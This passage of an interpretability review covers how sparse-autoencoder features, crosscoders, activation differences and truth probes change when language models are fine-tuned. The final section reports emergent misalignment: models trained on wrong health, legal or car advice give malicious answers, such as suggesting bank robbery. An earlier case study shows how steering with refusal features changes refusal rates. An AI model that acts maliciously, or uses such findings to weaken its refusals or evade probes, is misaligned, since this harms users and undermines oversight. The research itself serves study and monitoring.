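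The transfer results matched how much fine-tuning had changed the hidden states. The average cosine similarity between hidden states before and after fine-tuning was 0.965 for Mistral and 0.669 for Gemma. This check takes little compute and may predict whether a dictionary will transfer, but two models are too few to be sure. The Gemma model had also gone through general chat training before it was trained on code. All the test text came from the dictionaries' original training data, so it is unknown how well they would have done on mathematics or code.

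### Different features on the same tokens

Galichin and colleagues argue that good reconstruction is only partly explained by fine-tuning changing the hidden states very little. They trained dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and applied them to the chat versions, at an early, a middle and a late layer.

The experiment separated the effect of new text from the effect of new weights. Replacing ordinary web text with conversations, while keeping the base model, raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percent. Replacing the base model with the chat model as well added another 2 to 3 percent, so most of the deterioration came from the text. Comparing only the base model on web text with the chat model on conversations would have made all of it look like an effect of fine-tuning. Dictionaries trained on the chat models did about 9 percent better than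 the transferred ones, with a quarter as much training data. The Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any deterioration, possibly because their pretraining already included many conversations.

Next they ran base and chat models on identical text and selected the tokens where the two hidden states had a cosine similarity below 0.9. At a typical layer, these made up 13 to 17 percent of tokens. On these tokens, the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat model's hidden state had 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared error of simply substituting the base model's hidden state. The base dictionary could therefore describe much of what had changed.

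It did so with different features. The overlap (the number of features that fired in both models divided by the number that fired in either) was between 0.1 and 0.5. If 100 features fire in each model, they share about 18 at an overlap of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing concepts become active more than it creates new ones. The range applies only to tokens chosen because their hidden states had diverged, so overlap across all tokens is presumably higher.

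A case study on Gemma-2-2B connects the drift to behaviour using the refusal direction, which is the difference between the chat model's average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. Galichin and colleagues ranked the base dictionary's features by how much more strongly they fired on harmful requests, once in the base model and once in the chat model. The two lists of 64 features had only 5 in common. They then approximated the refusal direction as closely as they could from each list and added the result to the chat model's hidden states on 100 harmless requests. The chat model refused about half of the requests with the version built from its own list, but fewer than 5 percent with the version built from the base model's list.

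This shows that researchers can still use features from an old dictionary to influence a trained model if they choose the features again in that model. A list of safety features drawn up before training would have been nearly useless. But part of the mismatch may come from formatting, because the chat model received requests in a chat template and the base model received them as plain text.

### Similar hidden states, dissimilar features

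The chat models in these tests had gone through large-scale general training. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, began instead with a model that already followed instructions, Gemma 3 1B, and fine-tuned all its weights on one narrow task at a time. The training sets were small: 2,000 examples for three of the tasks and 50 for the fourth. Chopra then compared hidden states and feature values before and after training, using Google's published JumpReLU dictionaries for the original model. At layer 22 of 26, the cosines were as follows:

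| Fine-tuning task | Hidden states | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI) | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The change was smaller in earlier layers. After MultiNLI training, the feature cosine was 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.830 at layer 13. Chopra found the same pattern with dictionaries of 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 features; the table gives the results for the largest.

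Two hidden states with a cosine of 0.96 can still differ substantially. If they have equal length, the difference between them is $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.96}$, or 28 percent, of that length. Hidden states may also share a large constant part, which raises their cosine. For example, the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if every state has a first coordinate near 10, only the second coordinate distinguishes them, and its sign is reversed. An SAE can absorb the constant part into its decoder offset $b_{\text{dec}}$, which leaves the features to represent the remainder.

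Features can also change a great deal without spoiling the reconstruction, because many of them point in similar directions. Suppose two feature directions have a cosine of 0.9, and fine-tuning makes one fire in place of the other at the same strength. The feature cosine drops from 1 to 0, but if the decoder offset is zero, the old and new reconstructions still have a cosine of 0.9. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports a related result for models that match images with text. A penalty during fine-tuning kept the overall geometry of the hidden states almost unchanged, but the feature overlap was only 0.67.

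The firing thresholds probably make the change look larger than it is. Suppose 20 features have a threshold of 1. Ten score 1.02 and fire, and the other ten score 0.98 and do not. Fine-tuning lowers the scores of four firing features by 0.04 and raises the scores of four non-firing features by the same amount. The cosine between the scores before and after is 0.9997, but the cosine between the feature values, which are zero below the threshold, is 0.6. This small shift in scores produces a drop about as large as the one Chopra found after MultiNLI training. TopK dictionaries have the same weakness near the cutoff for the top k features, which could have lowered the overlaps in *Feature Drift*.

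Chopra's comparison has no noise baseline, so it is unknown how much of the drop arises this way. A simple baseline would add random changes to the original model's hidden states, scaled to lower the raw cosine to 0.96. If the feature cosine then fell to about 0.56, the result would mostly reflect the encoder's sensitivity to any disturbance. If it stayed near 0.9, fine-tuning must have moved the hidden states in directions to which the features are particularly sensitive. It would also help to count only features that clear their threshold by a good margin. The feature cosine fell steadily during training, from 0.740 after 400 MultiNLI examples to 0.557 after 2,000. This is evidence against random measurement error, but threshold effects could still explain the fall, since they would grow as the hidden states moved further.

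To measure how much drift any further training would cause, researchers need a second copy of the model trained for just as long on ordinary text, because random changes cannot show this. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, where they trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B repeatedly on the models' own output. At each of five rounds, they compared the result with a copy trained for the same number of steps on human text, and counted only the difference as damage. In Gemma, the old dictionary held up well at layer 5 and much worse at layer 19, so the late layers were again the most affected. Each series came from a single training run, so the variation between runs was not measured. A medical version would compare a model trained on clinical text with one trained on the same amount of general text, but no dictionary study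 described here does that.

### How concentrated the change is

Even if many features shift slightly, a few may account for much of the change that matters. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions, and applied the same dictionary to layer 25 before and after fine-tuning. The 100 features that changed most made up 25 percent of the total change, which is a lot for so few features, though the other 75 percent was spread over the rest of the dictionary.

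Setting the most-changed features to zero quickly lowered the model's accuracy on mathematics, while zeroing randomly chosen features had little effect. This contrast is weaker evidence than it appears, because features that changed a lot on mathematics problems must be active on them, while most random features are inactive there, so zeroing them changes nothing. Random features that are active as often as the most-changed ones would make a fairer comparison.

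Zhang and colleagues could also predict many of the changes without training the model. They put worked solutions into the original model's prompt and recorded which features changed, and 57 of the top 100 were the same as after fine-tuning. They then measured how strongly these features responded to questions from other subjects. In three models, the strength of the response predicted how much fine-tuning on mathematics would change performance in each subject, with a correlation above 0.7. A developer might use this method to guess whether medical training would disturb features related to doubt, but someone would first have to identify those features.

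### Specialist concepts missing from a general dictionary

A general dictionary may also lack features for rare technical concepts in medicine or law, even if the language model represents them and has not yet been fine-tuned. This is because SAEs learn features for patterns that are common in their training text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) tested a dictionary trained on educational web pages on the unmodified base model Qwen-2.5-7B. It explained 71.9 percent of the variance on general text but 57.1 percent on chemistry.

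SAE Boost freezes the old dictionary and trains a small second one, with 1,024 features, to predict the old one's errors on specialist text. Adding the two outputs raised explained variance on chemistry to 71.6 percent and left the result on general text almost unchanged. Retraining the whole dictionary on specialist text instead raised explained variance on United Nations debates from about 0.69 to 0.85, but lowered it on general text from 0.719 to 0.515.

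O'Neill and colleagues found a similar gap in medicine. They trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 models on 195,000 medical questions, and these explained 15 to 20 percent more variance than Google's general dictionaries with the same number of active features. Again, nobody had fine-tuned the language model.

If a general dictionary reconstructs a medical model's hidden states poorly on clinical notes, it may never have had the right features for such text. As with probes, researchers can check this by running the general model on the same notes and seeing whether the dictionary reconstructs its hidden states poorly too. A frozen dictionary also can't represent a concept that the model first learned during specialisation, unless a combination of existing features captures it. Crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on both models at once, are better suited to finding such concepts.

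### When a repaired dictionary reconstructs well

If an old dictionary no longer fits, it can be trained a little further on the new model, which takes little compute. The 2024 experiment with Mistral-7B did this. Gupte and colleagues found that further training repairs the reconstruction better than it repairs the features. In Pythia-160M, it removed most of the reconstruction damage, but a probe restricted to the best feature, or the best few, still did worse than in the control model. A probe that used the whole dictionary did about as well as in the control model, so the information was still there but spread over more features. In Gemma-2-2B, further training mostly repaired the probes as well.

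They also show why this can happen, using a simplified SAE without a sparsity rule. If $W$ contains the feature directions and $Q$ is any rotation, the rotated dictionary $WQ$ reconstructs exactly as well:

$$WQ\,(WQ)^\top = W\,QQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

Suppose a single feature indicates whether a question is answerable. Rotating that feature and an unrelated one together by 45 degrees makes each a mixture of the two. A probe that reads both features loses no information, but neither feature alone is now a clean indicator of answerability. Real SAEs have a sparsity rule that limits such rotations, so this argument shows only that the damage is possible.

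*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same mismatch in practice. Dictionaries from fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error and far fewer active features than those from base models, but the base models' dictionaries were much better at detecting machine-written text.

### What the medical tests leave out

Two studies have applied general dictionaries to medical models. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used dictionaries trained on Google's general Gemma 3 models to read MedGemma-4B. They report a reconstruction score of 0.997 (1 is perfect) on both medical and general prompts, far higher than the scores for chemistry in SAE Boost. Differences in the models and in how each study computes variance may account for much of the gap, since a few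 very large coordinates can dominate such a score.

They then looked for features that might explain why MedGemma answers the same question about an X-ray differently when the wording changes. One feature had a value of 0 for "Is there pleural effusion?" and 268 for "Is pleural fluid present?", and the answer changed from yes to no. Removing this feature's contribution restored the original answer and recovered 28 percent of the shift between yes and no, against an average of 8 percent for ten randomly chosen features. This was a single case, but it shows that a feature from a general dictionary can influence a medical model's answer. The feature's value also varied on hedged questions such as "Might there be pneumothorax?", but this is a response to doubt in the user's wording and may be unrelated to the model's own uncertainty.

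*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that indicate which of 17 broad disease categories a hospital discharge summary belongs to. It applied the feature dictionary of the base model Qwen3-8B to that model and to II-Medical-8B, a medical model from the same family. The best single features had an average AUROC of 0.881 in both models. The researchers chose these features separately for each model, which is closer to training a new probe on each model than to reusing the base model's probe. The result therefore doesn't show whether any one feature kept its meaning.

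They also trained a new dictionary on II-Medical-8B. The disease-category directions from the two dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.835. But each direction is the difference between two average reconstructions, so any two dictionaries that reconstruct the same hidden states well should roughly agree, whether or not they share individual features.

None of these studies tests whether features for truth, or for the limits of the model's knowledge, survive specialisation. Chopra's classification of disrupted features comes closest, since its category for conversational style includes hedging. But that category also includes greetings and offers of help, so the results cannot show what happened to expressions of doubt, let alone to any internal signal behind them.

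A high reconstruction score does not show that a dictionary has captured the knowledge-boundary signal, which separates questions the model can answer from those it cannot. A score of 0.997 leaves 0.3 percent of the variance unexplained, so a dictionary could reach that score while omitting a signal that accounted for 0.2 percent. A direct test would select features in the general model that fire differently on the two kinds of question. It would then relabel the questions by what the specialised model can answer and measure whether the same features still separate them in that model.

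Such a test could fail even if the signal survived, because the signal may not correspond to any one feature. In the Gemma-2-2B case study, the feature that best distinguished harmful requests in the chat model had a cosine of only 0.10 with the refusal direction, and the best combination of 64 features reached 0.51. If the knowledge-boundary signal is similarly spread across many features, researchers searching a dictionary for a single "I don't know" feature could find nothing in either model, even though an ordinary probe could detect the signal in both.

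## Feature dictionaries trained on both models together

A crosscoder learns from the hidden states of both models, so unlike a frozen dictionary, it can include concepts that first appear during fine-tuning. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024. Many features in early crosscoders seemed to exist only in the fine-tuned model, but a large share of these were artifacts of how the crosscoders were trained.

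### One set of features, two decoders

To train a crosscoder, researchers run both models on the same text and record each token's hidden state at the same layer. Call the state before fine-tuning $h^{\text{old}}$ and the state after it $h^{\text{new}}$. The encoder combines them into one value per feature:

$$f_j = \max\left(0,\; e_j^{\text{old}} \cdot h^{\text{old}} + e_j^{\text{new}} \cdot h^{\text{new}} + b_j\right)$$

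Each feature has two directions, $d_j^{\text{old}}$ and $d_j^{\text{new}}$. Two decoders use the same feature values to reconstruct the two hidden states:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{old}} = b^{\text{old}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{new}} = b^{\text{new}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{new}}$$

The original version minimises both reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\lVert h^{\text{old}} - \hat{h}^{\text{old}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{new}} - \hat{h}^{\text{new}} \rVert^2 + \mu \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{old}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert \right)$$

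This is called an L1 penalty. It charges each feature for its value multiplied by the total length of its two directions.

If a concept matters only in the new model, its direction in the old decoder should shrink to zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{old}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{old}} \rVert\right)}\right)$$

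*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) labels a feature as new if $\Delta_j$ is at least 0.9, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and specific to the old model if it is at most 0.1. A signal lost in fine-tuning would belong to the last group, but the paper concentrates on the new features and leaves the other groups largely unexplored.

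### Why early crosscoders overcounted new features

The L1 penalty can make a shared concept look new in two ways. One is complete shrinkage, in which a concept that is weaker in the old model disappears from the old decoder. Suppose a feature fires at a value of 1 and accurate reconstruction needs a direction of length 0.3 in the old model and 1 in the new one. Then $\Delta_j$ should be 0.85, which is below the cutoff for a new feature. But if $\mu$ is 0.6, the old direction's length $d$ minimises $(0.3 - d)^2 + 0.6d$, which gives $d = 0$. The new direction shrinks only to 0.7, so $\Delta_j$ is 1 and the feature counts as new.

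Adding the two lengths strengthens this effect. If the lengths are 1 and 0.1, deleting the shorter direction lowers the sum by 0.1. An ordinary SAE trained on the two hidden states joined end to end would instead penalise the combined length, $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2}$, which the same deletion would lower by only 0.005.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept as two features, one for each model. If both fire at the value $\alpha$ that the shared feature would have had, the reconstructions are identical and so is the penalty:

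$$\alpha\left(\lVert d^{\text{old}} \rVert + \lVert d^{\text{new}} \rVert\right) = \alpha \lVert d^{\text{old}} \rVert + \alpha \lVert d^{\text{new}} \rVert$$

Nothing in the training objective favours the shared feature over the pair.

To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly new feature and find the multiple $\beta$ of it that best fits the old model's hidden states $h^{\text{old}}(x_i)$ over many tokens $x_i$:

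$$\beta^{\text{old}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}}(x_i) \right\rVert^2$$

This method is called latent scaling. Dividing $\beta^{\text{old}}$ by the same quantity for the new model gives a ratio near 0 for a feature that is really new and near 1 for a shared one. For example, suppose a feature fires equally strongly on 100 tokens. If the new model represents the concept on all of them and the old model represents it just as strongly on 70, the ratio is about 0.7. Repeating the calculation separately on the reconstruction of the old hidden state and on the reconstruction error shows which artefact made a shared feature look new. The concept is in the error after complete shrinkage and in the reconstruction after latent decoupling.

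Their remedy replaces the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature values across a batch of tokens, at an average of 100 per token in most of their experiments. Shortening a direction then brings no direct saving, and splitting a concept in two takes up two of the limited places. They tried both methods on five pairs of models and counted a new feature as false if its scaling ratio was above 0.6:

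| Model and its additional training | "New" with L1 | False | "New" with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, general chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Meditron3-Gemma2-2B, medicine | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron-Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows compare a base model with its chat version. The medical row compares the chat version of Gemma-2-2B with a medical model built from it, which is closer to professional specialisation. The zero in that row means that no feature reached the cutoff of 0.9 for the relative decoder norm. However, 13 features in the same crosscoder had scaling ratios below 0.2, so the zero doesn't show that medical training added nothing.

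### What remained specific to chat models

The 134 features from Gemma-2-2B were mostly easy to interpret, and several concern honesty or refusal. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, another on stereotypes about race or gender, and another after the model has refused. Two fire when the user states something false. Another fires on requests that leave out necessary information, and one labelled "knowledge boundaries" fires when the model lacks access to information it needs. Lacking access to information may differ from never having learned a fact, so this feature may not be the knowledge-boundary signal that probes detect.

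Minder and colleagues tested two refusal features by adding each feature's direction to the chat model's hidden states for the question "How do I make cheese?" With the harmful-instructions feature, the model declined and cited safety precautions. With the stereotype feature, at five times the strength, it warned about harmful stereotypes. Both times it still went on to discuss cheese-making, so the features changed how the answer began more than whether the model answered.

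Features vary in how specific they are to the chat model. In the test for latent decoupling, the feature for an earlier refusal had a ratio of 0.06, but one of the false-information features had a ratio of 0.33, so the base model's reconstruction already contained some of that feature's direction.

The crosscoder also missed much of the difference between the two models. Minder and colleagues added the part it had learned to the base model's hidden states, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the next-word probabilities were from the chat model's own. Over full responses, this closed 59 percent of the gap, and adding only the part the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. Near the start of a response, the learned part closed 78 percent.

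### Subtracting one model from the other

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method that needs no dictionary. They ran 10,000 random web texts, unrelated to the fine-tuning data, through each model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's hidden state at a middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences at each position across the texts. They interpreted the results by finding which words the averages made a model predict and by adding the averages to the fine-tuned model's hidden states as it generated text.

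They tested 33 fine-tuned models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, that they or other researchers had given an unusual property, such as a set of false beliefs. In a model trained on false baking advice, the difference pointed to words such as "culinary", and adding it made the model answer unrelated requests with recipes. An AI agent that saw these results and could question the models five times identified the broad subject of training for 91 percent of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39 percent, even with 50 questions.

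The likely cause is overfitting. When every training document is about the same subject, a model can predict them better by representing that subject all the time. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues tested this in three models. They replaced each new model's hidden state with the old model's, but only along the direction of the average difference between the two. All three models then predicted their training documents less well, and two predicted ordinary text better.

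Mixing ordinary web text into the training data removed most of the trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents reduced it substantially. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade was no higher than the grade given for naming only the rough topic. However, the smallest Llama model also learned the false facts less well. Switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning made the trace slightly stronger.

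Ordinary professional training seems to leave much less of a trace than deliberately narrow training. The trace was almost absent in three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text, trained on biomedical, food or satellite images. General chat training left little or none. Results from deliberately narrow models may therefore exaggerate how visible specialisation is in a model trained on varied clinical material.

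Such a constant shift can also push an old probe's scores past its threshold, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. Subtracting an average over typical text would reveal that risk but could miss damage to the signal. Suppose answerable questions score 1 and unanswerable ones −1 before fine-tuning, and 0.5 and −0.5 afterwards. The gap between them has halved, but the changes are −0.5 and +0.5, which average to zero if there are equal numbers of each kind. To detect the damage, researchers would need to average the two kinds of question separately.

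### Crosscoders for small changes

BatchTopK corrects the overcounting but favours shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature lowers the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over a feature that lowers the error by 1.0 in only one model. When they tried choosing features separately for each model, they found more apparently new features but also more latent decoupling.

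This bias matters most after narrow fine-tuning, which may change hidden states only slightly. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term that rewards accurate reconstruction of the difference between the models. They set aside 20 percent of the dictionary for shared features and let only the other features, with values $z$, predict the difference:

$$\left\lVert \left(h^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}}\right) - \left(D^{\text{new}} - D^{\text{old}}\right) z \right\rVert^2$$

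Here $D^{\text{old}}$ and $D^{\text{new}}$ contain the two sets of decoder directions for those features. Part of the training text comes from the two models' replies to general prompts. Both models then process every reply, which makes differences between them easier to detect without access to the fine-tuning data.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they took the three features with the highest relative decoder norms and added or subtracted their directions. They report that the method found features that could bring out or suppress the trained behaviour, and did so more reliably than earlier crosscoders. In one model fine-tuned on harmful advice, a leading feature was associated with apologies and refusals, so the method can detect changes in a safety-related signal.

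These results show that narrow training changes features that influence behaviour, but they cannot show how many features it creates. The method reserves most of the dictionary in advance for differences between the models, and picking the top three always yields three candidates, so the steering tests are better evidence than any count of features.

### Has the signal moved or gone?

Model stitching learns a map from one model's hidden states to another's. The map is affine, meaning that it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

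$$T(h) = Ah + c$$

To test a specialised model, researchers could use ordinary unlabelled text to learn a map from its hidden states back to the general model's, then apply the general model's probe to the mapped states. If the probe fails on the unmapped states but works on the mapped ones, the information is still present, and the map can undo the change in how it is represented. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where fine-tuning rotated the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions, a map that reversed the rotation would raise the old probe's AUROC from 0.955 back to 0.998. If fine-tuning had made the hidden states of the two groups identical, no map could separate them.

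For a probe with direction $w$ and offset $b$, the score of a mapped state is

$$w \cdot (Ah + c) + b = (A^\top w) \cdot h + (w \cdot c + b)$$

This is itself a linear probe on the specialised model, with direction $A^\top w$. Unlike an ordinary new probe, it does not use labels from the specialised model to choose its direction, so it cannot have fitted accidental patterns in those labels.

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) tested such maps between models of different sizes from the same family, not between a model and its fine-tuned version. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and transferred to Pythia-160M with a map worked about as well as a probe trained directly on Pythia-160M. Directions that make a model reply in a particular language transferred less reliably between Gemma-2-2B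 and Gemma-2-9B, working well for some languages and poorly for others.

Their results also suggest how to interpret a probe's failure on mapped states. When they passed GPT-2-small's hidden states through a map and into the later layers of GPT-2-medium, the prediction loss was 3.08, almost the same as the small model's own loss of 3.07 and well above the medium model's 2.77. The map therefore did not supply what the small model lacked. In the other direction the loss was 3.35, worse than either model alone, so a map can also lose information that was there. If the old probe fails, researchers should still train a new one before concluding that the signal has gone.

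A successful result also needs careful interpretation, because the map is trained to predict the general model's hidden states. If specialisation added a medical fact that the general model lacked, an accurate map may reproduce the general model's uncertainty about it. The old probe would then correctly measure the general model's knowledge instead of the specialised model's. Testing on questions that only one of the two models can answer would reveal this problem.

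### Does fine-tuning create new features?

Crosscoders give some support to the view that fine-tuning reuses old features and adds few new ones. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled only 134 of 73,728 features as new after Gemma-2-2B's chat training, and none after the medical training. The L1 crosscoder also had 109 pairs in which a feature specific to the base model and one specific to the chat model had nearly the same direction. About 60 percent of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that chat training kept the concept but changed when the model used it. The feature-drift study reached a similar conclusion with frozen dictionaries.

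The number of features that appear new depends partly on the sparsity rule. On the same two Gemma models, the L1 penalty gives 24 times as many new features as BatchTopK, and each rule has a known bias. Latent scaling reduces the dependence on decoder lengths, but its result varies with the cutoff. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 features have ratios below 0.2 and 979 below 0.4. Even the larger number is only 1.3 percent of the dictionary, so the claim that most features are shared is fairly well supported. The claim that the new features are unimportant is much less certain, because the part of the difference between the models that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct affected full responses as much as its features did.

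Crosscoders also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that fires in new situations. Both models share a single value for each feature, so if the chat model uses an old concept where the base model doesn't, the crosscoder may represent it with a feature labelled as new. Large dictionaries can also make new representations look old. Gemma-2-2B's hidden states have 2,304 coordinates, and a dictionary of 73,728 features can approximate many new directions by combining old ones. Good reconstruction from old features is therefore weak evidence that the model reuses them. Du and colleagues' experiments with copied hidden states, which don't use dictionaries, found both reuse and new representations.

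Uncertainty signals may not survive medical training even if it creates almost no new features, because an existing feature can stop firing on the questions where it is needed. Researchers could test this by checking whether the false-information and knowledge-boundary features in Gemma-2-2B's chat version fire on the same questions in Meditron3-Gemma2-2B, after relabelling the questions that medical training taught the model to answer.

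## The internal signal for true and false statements

The truth direction separates statements that a model treats as true from those it treats as false. In the models tested so far, general chat training has hardly changed it. Training on wrong medical advice rotates it much more, although probes trained afterwards can still separate true statements from false ones. Ordinary professional training uses correct material, but there is less evidence about how it affects the truth direction, and most of that evidence is indirect.

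### What the truth direction measures

Researchers find the direction by taking the difference in means, or training a linear probe, on simple statements whose truth or falsity is undisputed, such as "The city of Paris is in France". What the model treats as true nearly always matches what is true for these statements, but the two can differ on harder material. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia should place that sentence on the true side. It will then answer a quiz question about the capital incorrectly, even though its truth direction works correctly.

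Accuracy therefore depends on where individual statements fall along the direction, and fine-tuning can move a statement without moving the direction. For example, when good medical training teaches a model about a drug interaction, the sentence describing that interaction should move to the true side while the direction stays the same.

Willingness to tell the truth concerns only what the model writes. A model asked to advertise a worthless supplement can write claims that its hidden states represent as false. Fine-tuning could make such claims more common without changing the truth direction, in which case a probe could still detect them.

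### General chat training

Du and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B and three of Mistral-7B. One was the base model, one had learned only from example replies (supervised fine-tuning), and the instruct version had gone through all the stages of chat training. The test statements covered subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols. Each prompt gave two true and two false examples, followed by a new statement for the model to label TRUE or FALSE. The truth direction $t$ was the difference in means at the prompt's last token, and the probe used it directly:

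$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h \cdot t}}$$

They built the probe from five sets of statements and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning the vocabulary of one subject. These are the accuracies for Llama, in percent:

| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct model's own probe | Base probe on instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.06 | 94.65 | 95.91 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.16 | 95.18 | 98.94 |
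| Inventors | 92.72 | 88.73 | 92.18 |
| Animal classes | 97.20 | 98.75 | 96.46 |
| Element symbols | 92.02 | 96.18 | 95.13 |
| Assorted facts | 77.05 | 82.47 | 80.86 |

On the instruct model, the base model's probe averages 93.2 percent accuracy and the instruct model's own probe 92.7 percent. Each probe is more accurate on three of the six sets, always by less than 4 points. The supervised version and the Mistral models gave similar results. On the cities set, the base probe is much more accurate on the instruct model than on the base model itself. The threshold alone may explain this, because the probe has no offset to adjust and is less accurate when the hidden states are not centred around zero.

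The old direction also works for steering. Du and colleagues added it to the hidden states for false statements, to push the answer towards TRUE, and subtracted it for true ones. Let $P$ be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) on false statements before the change and $\tilde{P}$ the same average afterwards. The effect is

$$\frac{\tilde{P} - P}{1 - P}$$

A shift from −0.8 to 0.8 would score 1.6 / 1.8, or 0.89. On statements about cities, the base model's direction scored 0.90 in the instruct model, and the instruct model's own direction scored 0.88. The two scores differed by at most 0.04 on all six sets.

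These results have a weakness that matters for specialised models. The probe reads the hidden state just before the model answers TRUE or FALSE, so $t$ may partly represent the word the model is about to write. Steering cannot rule this out, because it is judged by whether it changes that same word. In Du and colleagues' models, the intended answer and the truth almost always agree. They can differ in a model trained to give wrong answers, as they did in Jayabahu's game with a secret bit.

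Du and colleagues also looked at where the models store facts. Within a single model, they copied the hidden state of one token at one layer from a true statement into a false one, and measured how far this raised

$$\log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

Copying had the most effect at the sentence's subject, its object and the last token. In the Llama family, the maps of influential positions before and after chat training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, one of which came from the fine-tuning data. However, the values at some individual positions changed by up to half of the scale.

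The places where facts are stored therefore stayed much the same, although Du and colleagues had shown by copying between models that chat training also adds new representations of facts. A truth probe can apparently keep working through such changes because it depends on only one direction staying in place. The refusal direction was much less stable, and the neurons that Du and colleagues examined did not explain the change in confidence.

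The findings above cover broad chat training and one-sentence facts. Professional text is harder for a probe, even when the model stays the same. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested truth probes on medical questions and found that changing the register, such as from formal to everyday wording, left the truth direction largely intact. The probes did fail on negated statements and when switched to a different collection of texts.

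### Training on wrong professional advice

A harder test is to train a model on false professional answers. In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning on insecure computer code could make a model give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, then showed that fine-tuning on wrong advice can do the same.

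Researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and personal finance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Some of the obviously wrong answers were extreme, such as telling a person never to see a doctor. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time and asked each resulting model 44 unrelated questions. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. For example, a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to catch when screening a dataset by eye.

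The share of misaligned answers varies widely between experiments. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained models on bad medical advice and found rates of 12.6 percent for Qwen2.5-14B, 10 percent for Qwen3-8B and 6 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, found 28.5 percent for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, although half of the training data was harmless chat. The test questions, judges and training settings differed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models and concluded that size was a strong predictor. The smaller models in Sturgeon and colleagues' study became misaligned under a recipe that other researchers had designed to cause misalignment, so their rates are weak evidence of how often it would happen by accident.

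To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from the model's pretraining data. They applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning and listed the 1,000 features whose activity on the test questions had risen most. Then they steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

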